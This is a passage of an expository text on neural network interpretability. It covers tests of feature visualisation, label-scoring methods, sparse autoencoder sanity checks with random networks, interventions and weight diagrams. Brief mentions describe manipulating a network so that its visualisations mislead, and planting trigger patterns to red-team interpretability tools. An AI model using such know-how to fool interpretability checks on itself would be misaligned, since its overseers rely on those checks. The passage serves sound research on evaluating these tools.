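A synthetic image might be a poor guide to what a unit responds to, because it might activate the unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class and so it is clear what the unit should respond to. If a synthetic image for the cat unit contains what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

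For ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten synthetic images each and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared pairs of images by rank correlation, which measures whether the same activations are high and the same ones low in both. They then put the result for each layer on a common scale:

score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_synthetic is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, r_same is that between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is that between photographs of different classes. For example, if these were 0.22, 0.40 and 0.20, the score would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that synthetic images of cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 would mean that they resemble them no more than photographs of other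 classes do.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end is expected, because the optimisation targets a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity followed the same pattern.

Synthetic images look odd, so the low scores might only reflect their unfamiliarity. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a data set of objects that belong to none of the network's classes. The network still processed photographs of the same kind of object far more similarly than it processed synthetic images and photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the low scores, although synthetic images may be more unusual than anything in NINCO.

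The check is also limited to class units, whereas most published feature visualisations show hidden channels. It appears to compare activations position by position, since the count of 802,816 values for the largest layer includes every position in the image. A synthetic image that repeats a cat's eye all over could therefore get a low score even if it activates the same channels as a real cat. The same problem affects two photographs with cats in different parts of the frame, but probably less.

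An image that passes the check may still be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if the synthetic image for a grass unit showed a realistic cow on grass, it would pass but mislead viewers into thinking the unit responds to cows.

They conclude that feature visualisations do not currently explain how networks process natural images, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten classes in one network. They still recommend using the method, alongside examples from a data set, to explore a network and form hypotheses, and using something else to confirm them. The baseball that changed a network's classification from grey whale to great white shark fits this advice, because researchers got the idea from an icon and then tested it with altered photographs.

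### What a maximum leaves open

Better optimisation can't fully solve the problem, because even a perfect search finds only the extremes of a unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on input x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose feature visualisation works perfectly and returns the inputs x_max and x_min, where f is highest and lowest, along with the corresponding values f_max and f_min. A reader then uses some rule D to turn these four items into a prediction D(x) for every other input x.

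One rule requires no insight at all. Always predicting the midpoint between f_min and f_max can never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem says that no other rule can guarantee anything better. For any neural network unit f and any rule D, there is another possible unit f′ with the same four items for which

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2,

where the maximum is over all inputs x.

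The proof needs only two functions. With a single input x between 0 and 1, take

- p(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)
- q(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

```
1.00 |                q   q   q   q   *
0.75 |            q               p
0.50 |        q               p
0.25 |    q               p
0.00 |*   p   p   p   p
      0              0.5              1
```

The stars mark the points where p and q meet. Both functions reach their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, p is 0 and q is 1. A reader who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both functions, so any prediction at x = 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The reader can't tell whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Each function is flat in places, so an extreme value occurs at more than one input, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would remove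 these ties and hardly change the gap between p and q at x = 0.5.

The extremes do fully determine some very simple functions, such as a constant function. They also determine a straight-line function of one input, because only one line passes through two points. If a reader knows a low enough limit on the steepness of f, they can also tell from the extremes whether a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that f only ever increases, or that it consists of straight pieces, is not enough.

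With two inputs, knowing where a unit's output is lowest and highest doesn't show which inputs the unit is connected to, even for straight-line functions. Suppose one unit computes a and another computes 1 − b, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Both outputs are lowest at a = 0, b = 1 and highest at a = 1, b = 0, but the first unit is connected only to a and the second only to b.

Running the ascent from several starting points would distinguish these two units, because ascent on the first would leave b at its starting value. This no longer works if each unit also depends very slightly on the other input. Suppose the first unit has weights of 1 on a and −0.01 on b, and the second has weights of 0.01 on a and −1 on b. Any ascent that runs long enough then ends at a = 1, b = 0 for both units, so the final image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that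 a penalty on large inputs can help with functions this simple, because the best input is then proportional to the weights.

The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found, because it rules out a guarantee for every possible unit, while the experiment measured success on particular units in a trained network. Training might well favour units whose behaviour between the extremes is easy to guess. Nobody has shown how often it does, and a reader looking at one image cannot tell whether its unit is one of the easy ones.

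For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at the start of the ascent. People tended to predict a unit better when this turn was smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's scores. How far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship to the scores, so this is only tentative early evidence about which units are easier to predict.

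They also showed that someone with access to a network can change what its feature visualisations depict with almost no change to its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

### Strongest examples and written labels

Photographs did better than synthetic images in most of these tests, but the photographs that activate a channel most strongly also fail to show how it responds to other images. Two channels can share their ten strongest photographs and still respond differently to nearly all others.

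The problem also occurs in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model, and looked at those that most strongly activated a chosen unit in the final layer. The sentences seemed to share a consistent pattern, but the pattern was illusory. The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to ordinary text collections containing only a small fraction of possible English sentences. They recommend repeating such analyses on several data sets.

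Researchers often summarise the examples in a short label, such as "dogs" or "legal terms". A label can be too narrow or too broad, and some common scoring methods don't detect one of these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. The data set contains six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three.

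| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the unit. Overlap is the Network Dissection score, calculated by counting pictures instead of areas. The label "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but "pet" is the single best label only when labels are scored by overlap.

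Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. In the missing labels test, they start with a correct label and randomly delete half of the marks showing which inputs fit it, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they mark more inputs at random until twice as many are marked, which makes the label too broad. They required a good score to fall noticeably in both cases for more than 90% of units.

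Only five of the 18 scoring methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the extra labels test completely, as its score did not fall for any unit. Showing people a unit's strongest examples and asking whether a label fits them amounts to measuring recall. The people who rated Network Dissection's labels did roughly this, so their ratings couldn't reveal labels that were too broad.

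Most of the failures involved units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and its label fits exactly those 10. If someone wrongly adds 10 more inputs to the label, it still classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly, although half of the inputs it covers are now wrong. The overlap score falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features, so the choice of score is especially important for them.

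The same problem affects the experiments with people. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the task that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used as close to AUC, a score that failed the extra labels test. For example, a participant who thinks that a dog channel detects animals in general will still choose correctly unless the weakly activating photograph also shows an animal. An accuracy of 80% may therefore overstate how precisely people understood the channels.

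### Units with a known answer

For most hidden channels, nobody knows the right label, so it is hard to tell whether a display is misleading. Units in a classifier's final layer are an exception, because training assigns each one a class. Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts to check how reliably each scoring method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives nearly 0, correlation averaged 0.88, overlap 0.81 and recall 0.67. These results support the simpler tests, though a method that works on final-layer units may do less well on hidden ones.

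Researchers can also plant a feature by training a network so that a small, unusual pattern triggers a particular wrong answer. They then test whether people can identify the pattern from an interpretability tool's pictures. Casper and colleagues (2023) used this method with human participants to evaluate synthetic images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

Synthetic images can have an advantage over photographs in revealing planted features. If the pattern appears in none of the available photographs, no selection of strongest examples can reveal it, but an optimiser may still find it because it works from the network itself. But a planted pattern may be simpler and more strongly represented than the features a network learns on its own, so a tool's failure to find one is more informative about the tool than success.

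### Several descriptions for one unit

A single label cannot fully describe a polysemantic unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that gives each unit in a language model five descriptions. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread evenly across that range, and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Another language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest passages. One unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had been labelled as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

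The researchers scored each description by generating text to match it and measuring how well the unit's activation separated that text from unrelated text. A score of 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the five descriptions for each unit averaged 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 for an earlier method that gives each unit one description. The best of the five averaged 0.85, but the best of five attempts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the descriptions are no better.

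The researchers measured this effect in a control experiment by giving units descriptions that belonged to other units. The best of five still scored 0.65, so this is the fairest baseline for the 0.85, which is considerably higher. The results were weaker on sparse-autoencoder features from a Gemma model, where the best of five scored 0.54 and a rival method scored 0.58, neither clearly better than chance. This may be because PRISM selects passages by their average activation over up to 512 tokens, which could overlook features that respond to just one or two words.

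A description can also score well while covering only a small part of what the unit responds to, because the score is a version of two measures that failed the missing labels test. That is reasonable for judging one description out of five, but the score doesn't show whether the five together cover the unit. The comparison with human judgement is too small to settle this, since one co-author labelled the groups for six units.

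PRISM also sorts every unit's passages into five groups, however many meanings the unit has. When the groups' descriptions are nearly the same, the researchers take this as a sign that the unit has a single meaning. Because all the passages come from one collection of web text, the descriptions can include only patterns that occur there.

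## Do the displayed features belong to the network or to its data?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct one layer's activations accurately from few active features, and this training does not depend on how later layers use those activations. Some interpretability researchers therefore argue that sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations rather than of the network.

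Features of the activations concisely describe the numbers a layer produces on some data set. Features of the network are the quantities its computations use, so a diagram built from them should need few connections to explain how one layer leads to the next. The two can coincide, but the autoencoder's training doesn't ensure this. The same concern applies to any method that breaks up a single layer's activations in isolation, including looking at individual units.

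### Patterns the later layers don't use

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and y = x² in every example in the data. Its hidden units compute 3x and 2y, and its output is their sum. The network doesn't use the relationship between x and y, but a scatter plot of its hidden activations will still show a curve. That curve comes from the data, though a viewer could easily think the network had learned it. Real data contain far more relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use, and many of them remain visible in the activations.

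Even when the later layers use a pattern, a sparse autoencoder may divide it differently from how they do. For example, a layer might represent temperature as a position along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 500 features could assign each feature a short stretch of the curve. The later layers might instead use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but divide it more finely around freezing point, where small differences affect the answer. Most of the 500 features would then match none of the 100 directions.

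### One composed feature or two simple ones

A layer might represent coloured shapes with four numbers, one each for red, blue, square and circle. One set of four features has a feature for each colour and each shape, while another has a feature for each combination of colour and shape.

| Picture | Activations | Active features, separate set | Active features, composed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | red, square | red square |
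| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | red, circle | red circle |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | blue, square | blue square |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | blue, circle | blue circle |

Both sets rebuild all the activations perfectly, but the composed set needs only one active feature per picture, so training that rewards sparsity will favor it. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature activations, with each feature's vector **d** scaled to length 1. For a red square, the two separate features each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The composed feature has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower whatever weight the penalty has in training.

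Two networks could share this layer and use it differently. In network A, one later unit responds to red and another to square, so the network uses colour and shape separately. In network B, a single later unit computes ReLU(red + square − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three pictures. The separate features describe network A better, and the composed features describe network B better. But an autoencoder given only this layer's activations gets the same input from both networks, so it can't match its features to the network.

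Sparse autoencoders aren't always biased towards composed features. Suppose three colours and three shapes are present at once. If every pair has its own active feature, nine composed features are active, compared with six separate ones. The penalty on the number of active features then favours the separate set, which is again right for a network like A and wrong for one like B.

### By-products of a calculation

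A layer's activations can also contain directions that are only by-products of a calculation. For example, three units might compute h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 2), while the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The sum equals x² at these four points and follows straight lines between them. The next layer uses only one direction in the space of activations, (1, 2, 2), which can't be identified from the activations alone. If the next layer's weights were (1, −2, 1) instead, the same activations would produce 0, 1, 0, 0, and the network would detect values of x near 1.

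Here, looking at the next layer's weights solves the problem. But in a large network, many calculations may share the same units. If a layer of 40,000 units carried out 80,000 calculations with ten units each, the average unit would take part in 20 of them. Each calculation might need only one direction in the ten-dimensional space that its units span. A sparse autoencoder could find many of the other directions, and the examples that activate them most strongly would still look related to the calculation. An analyst might notice a problem only after seeing that the features had very complicated connections to the next layer.

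### Is a readable description enough?

One reply is that a readable description is useful even if the network organises things differently. In the example of coloured shapes, everything red is either a red square or a red circle, so someone who has only those composed features can still work out what red does by looking at the effects of both.

The researchers who make the argument answer that one could defend plain units in the same way. Units describe the activations exactly, and every feature is some combination of them, so in principle one could work out the network's features from its units by studying the later layers. But the autoencoder was meant to save that work. The reply they are answering still has some force, because plain units are often polysemantic. It is much better to know which concepts a layer represents, without knowing how the network groups them, than to know neither.

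Another reply is that weights alone don't reveal what a feature means. A classifier that separates A from B might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, even if its weights are the same. This is a good reason to keep looking at data, but it doesn't conflict with the argument that the choice of features should also depend on the network's computations.

Transcoders use more information about those computations, because they learn to predict a layer's output from its input. But suppose a layer only rotates a plane, and the data lie on a complicated curve in that plane. The curve is present in both the input and the output, so a transcoder may still divide it into features unrelated to the rotation. The researchers accept that ordinary transcoders have this problem, and suggest using information from several layers at once or decomposing the network's parameters instead of its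 activations.

Critics also reply that experiments can distinguish features of the network from features of the data. Researchers can randomise the network's weights and see whether the features still appear, or alter a feature and see whether the output changes.

### Heat maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation as a check on saliency maps, the attribution heat maps used in computer vision. They randomised a trained network's weights cumulatively, layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. If a map hardly changes when the weights become random, it can't show much about what the network learned. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

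Maps of the raw gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a trained network.

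The shape of a bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Gradient times input always gives black pixels a score of zero, so a white digit on a black background remains visible even if the scores inside it are random.

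The choice of images can affect the outcome of the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to recognise a shape, another a digit in the same images, and a third had random weights. Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient both passed this version of the check. They highlighted the object the network had learned to recognise, and the maps from the random network looked different. An edge detector would have outlined the same objects for all three networks, so guided backpropagation must do more than detect edges. When an image contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

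A method that passes may still be wrong about which pixels mattered, because low similarity between maps shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original check to a new image classifier and goes too far in taking low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A plain activation map would usually pass too, because random weights produce different activations, but it wouldn't show the network's connections.

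### Random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance results.

The paper describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found components of its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They deliberately didn't correct for the number of components tested, and they don't expect these correlations to survive such a correction. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and its accuracy was better than chance. A likely reason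 is that random layers preserve a lot of information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to the sentiment. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in the activations, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared autoencoders trained on activations from several versions of each model:

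- the trained model;
- the model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, with or without the original word vectors;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared.

For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 features, based on text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Other researchers had earlier also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

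One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This is possible because each word still has its own fixed, though random, vector, which a feature can detect. The control prevents this by changing the vector each time the word appears.

Random layers can preserve this kind of structure. Suppose a layer's activations are **x** = D**z**, where only a few entries of **z** are active at once and D contains a direction for each entry. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. This changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of **z** active, so an autoencoder may be able to find them in either layer. Non-linear steps complicate this calculation. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random network can even make its input look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results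 for Pythia.

Trained and random models differed in a way that the average scores did not show. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from earlier to later layers in the trained models but not in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature meaningful, since features from the control had high entropy and poor descriptions. But the trained version of the largest model also had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions, which is better evidence of learning.

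So these results leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something in a trained network that isn't in a random one, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also point out that even a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. A fully random network is a crude comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network.

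### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations with known features, packing 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered nearly all of them and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features, as expected from the argument about mismatched features.

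They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A feature normally learns both **e**, the vector for what it responds to, and **d**, the vector for what it adds. In the random baselines, one of these stayed at its random starting value, or **d** could move only a limited distance from it. These are the results for one kind of autoencoder with about 160 active features at a time:

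| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| **d** stays near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| **d** fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **e** fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept test measures how well the best single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by coincidence. Automatic descriptions were also nearly as accurate for the version with **d** near a random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

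According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they do so only if one picks the best baseline separately for each measure. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

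The baseline that did best is also less random than it sounds. Its **d** had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a vector has almost no chance of being able to reach any particular true feature, but it can be useful without reaching one. It can have a similarity of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can bring **d** much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the concept score from 0.66 to 0.64.

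Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. That is reasonable, because these tests show that partly random features can score well, but can't show which features of a fully trained autoencoder belong to the network.

### Removing or adding a feature

Interventions test particular features more directly. To ablate a feature with direction **d** and activation z, one subtracts its contribution, z**d**, from the layer's activations and runs the later layers on the result. To steer with it, one adds c**d**, where c is a chosen strength. If the output changes, **d** has a causal influence on it.

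Interventions can rule out some directions. In the network that approximates x², adding (2, −1, 0) to the three units doesn't change the sum h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃, because 2 − 2 = 0, so the next layer doesn't use that direction. But adding (1, 0, 0) raises the sum by 1, even though the next layer uses the direction (1, 2, 2). Steering works with any direction that overlaps with a relevant one, and a larger coefficient c can make up for a smaller overlap.

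Ablating the composed feature "red square" also has a clear effect in network A. It changes the activations for a red square from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0), which switches off the later units for red and for square. An experimenter could conclude that the network uses a red-square feature, when it uses colour and shape separately. A more specific intervention is to replace red with blue and keep the square. In network A, this switches off the red unit and leaves the square unit on. In network B, it switches off the only later unit, as does replacing the square with a circle. These results distinguish the two networks, but the experimenter has to think of both possibilities first.

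The researchers who made the features-of-activations argument answer the reply about interventions in a similar way. They agree that steering gives some evidence about whether a feature is causal. But an experimenter often doesn't know exactly what should happen when a network's true feature changes, and a direction very close to the true one will have almost the same effect.

A network may still use a feature even if removing it has no effect on the output. Suppose that an output is the larger of two features, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, where several pathways may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. An experimenter who tests one pathway at a time can therefore miss all of them, or find one sufficient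 pathway and mistake it for the whole explanation. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions to investigate more detailed questions about the network.

Steering can also produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. For example, forcing b to 1 while a is 1 would do this in the earlier network y = ReLU(2a − 3b).

The fact-editing scores above come from an intervention of this kind. The researchers trained a mask to choose which feature activations for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The baseline with **d** fixed at random scored only slightly higher, at 0.55. In a later layer of the same model, every version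 scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones, so the test provides very little evidence about features there. Even a high score applies to the whole set of features the mask selects, which could include many features that each overlap only slightly with the direction the model uses.

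## How can the connections between hidden channels be drawn?

Changing a feature and watching the output can show that the feature affects later layers, but not which connections carry the effect. Those connections are in the network's weights. In the first layer of an image network, each filter has one weight per colour at each position, so software can display the weights as a small colour image, usually with mid-grey for zero. Many of these images contain a few parallel stripes, and those filters respond to edges that run in the same direction as the stripes.

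In this layer, the picture of a filter's weights also shows the input that activates the filter most. The filter's activation before the ReLU is a weighted sum of pixel values, and among inputs with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest activation.

Hidden filters have too many incoming channels for such a display. A filter with a 5 × 5 window over a layer of 256 channels has 256 weights at each position, or 6,400 in all, while a pixel on a screen has only three colour values. The incoming channels also lack labels, so a large weight on channel 137 is harder to interpret than a large weight on red.

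A quick way around the first problem, used in *Visualizing Weights*, is to compress the incoming channels into three groups and show the groups as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures have smooth spatial patterns, which are a sign that the channel has learned something. They can also expose oddities, such as the horizontal bands that appear in the weights of the last few layers when a network averages over the whole image after its last convolution. But each colour stands for a mixture of unlabelled channels, so the picture reveals little about the channel's role in the network.

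### Labelled grids

A more informative drawing starts from the arithmetic of a convolution. Before the ReLU, the activation of outgoing channel o at position (x, y) is

s_o(x, y) = b_o + Σ W[Δx, Δy, i, o] · a_i(x + Δx, y + Δy),

where a_i is the activation of incoming channel i, b_o is a constant, and the sum runs over all incoming channels and all relative positions (Δx, Δy) in the window. The weights W form an array with four dimensions: relative x, relative y, input channel and output channel. With 96 outgoing channels, the layer in the example above has 614,400 weights.

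The connections between one input channel and one output channel form a 5 × 5 grid of numbers, which is easy to draw. Each number gives the sign and strength of the connection at one relative position. Feature visualisations of the two channels, placed one at each end of the grid, give it a meaning. *Visualizing Weights* compares these images to the variable names in a program.

Olah and colleagues drew such a grid for two curve detectors in neighbouring layers of InceptionV1, both tuned to the same orientation. The positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Schematically, with a dot for weights near zero, a grid of this kind looks like this:

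```
 .  -  -  -  .
 -  +  +  +  -
 +  +  -  +  +
 +  -  .  -  +
 .  .  .  .  .
```

The later channel activates when the earlier one detects pieces of curve at many points along a longer curve. The grid shows the relative positions at which the earlier channel excites the later one.

A channel has many inputs, so researchers often place several grids side by side, an arrangement called small multiples. For two families of channels, they can fill a table with one row per earlier channel and one column per later channel. In the table for curve detectors, earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite the later one all along its curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it all along the curve. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where they align better. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later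 detector, so a reader who understands one column can predict the others.

Small multiples need a common colour scale, or a weak connection can look as strong as a powerful one. Even with a common scale, the depth of colour doesn't measure influence. If someone multiplies a channel's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, because ReLU(10s) = 10 × ReLU(s), but every connection leaving that channel is drawn a tenth as strong. To compare connections from two channels, a reader also needs to know how large each channel's activations usually are.

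Weight diagrams can also show how a network assembles a complex feature from simpler ones. Olah and colleagues traced the detection of dog heads through four layers of InceptionV1. Two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, inhibit each other at each step. Later channels combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Channels for a head with a neck have positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head belongs. The network could have used a much simpler method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, and a synthesised image of the final channel might not have shown which method it used.

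### Weights by position and by group

One can also fix the output channel and a relative position in the same array, and keep all the input channels. This gives a vector of weights, one per input channel. Feature visualisation works on any weighted combination of channels, so it can turn this vector into an image of what the output channel responds to at that position. Voss and colleagues did this at every position for a car channel and arranged the images in a grid, which shows window-like shapes above wheel-like ones.

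This grid resembles the activation grids described earlier, but it shows what one channel responds to at each position in its window, so it doesn't require a photograph. It fails where a channel responds to several unrelated things at the same position. If the weights there are equally strong for car windows and dog ears, the optimiser may blend the two or show only one.

Another approach is to look for groups of input channels that many output channels use in the same way. High-low frequency detectors are a family of channels that respond to fine texture on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *Visualizing Weights* takes six of them and factorises their weights from an earlier layer, with a method like the one for neuron groups. Two groups of input channels account for much of the pattern, one for high frequencies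 and one for low frequencies. For each detector, the weight from input channel i is then approximately

W[Δx, Δy, i] ≈ A(Δx, Δy) · h_i + B(Δx, Δy) · l_i,

where h_i and l_i are channel i's shares in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. All six detectors share these two lists, and each has its own grids A and B. Ordinary non-negative factorisation can't represent inhibition, so the method has to allow negative numbers in one of the factors or treat excitation and inhibition separately.

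With a 5 × 5 window and 192 input channels, six detectors would have 28,800 weights. The factorised version would need only 684 numbers, made up of two grids of 25 for each detector and two shared lists of 192. It would also let a reader see at once that the detectors differ mainly in which side each group occupies.

However, each group is a mixture of channels that someone has to interpret. The five channels pictured for the high-frequency group contribute 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and the five for the low-frequency group contribute between 0.34 and 0.44. No single channel dominates either group, so the label "high frequency" summarizes several channels that may differ in other ways.

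Groups are also awkward to use with the ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. If two channels have sums of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, their total is 0, the same as if both sums were 0. After the ReLU, the first pair totals 1 and the second totals 0, so the total before the ReLU doesn't determine the total after it. If every channel has its own set of groups, the drawings also don't join into a larger diagram until someone converts the groups back into channels.

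### Connections across several layers

Sometimes the channels of interest are two or more layers apart, with no single weight between them. For these, *Visualizing Weights* uses expanded weights. An expanded weight is the sum of the products of the weights along each path between the two channels, ignoring the ReLUs in between. If h feeds two intermediate units with weights 2 and 1, and these feed y with weights 3 and −1, the expanded weight from h to y is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. In practice, researchers compute expanded weights by taking gradients through the model after removing each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one, so they don't need to know how the software stores the weights.

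The curve-detector grids already show expanded weights. In that part of InceptionV1, the network squeezes many channels into a few to reduce the computation in the following 5 × 5 convolution. The channels in this bottleneck are often polysemantic, so a drawing that stopped there would be hard to read. Olah and colleagues instead multiply the weights on either side of the bottleneck, which ignores one ReLU.

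Looking further back can also reveal a simpler pattern. The channel mixed3b 208 detects black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs are five channels that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre of the window.

When expanded weights cover many layers, they often form smooth shapes that look like drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues report that this smoothness is typical, but they don't know how to interpret it.

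Ignoring the ReLUs can also remove a real connection from the picture. Take

- u₁ = ReLU(h)
- u₂ = ReLU(−h)
- y = u₁ + u₂

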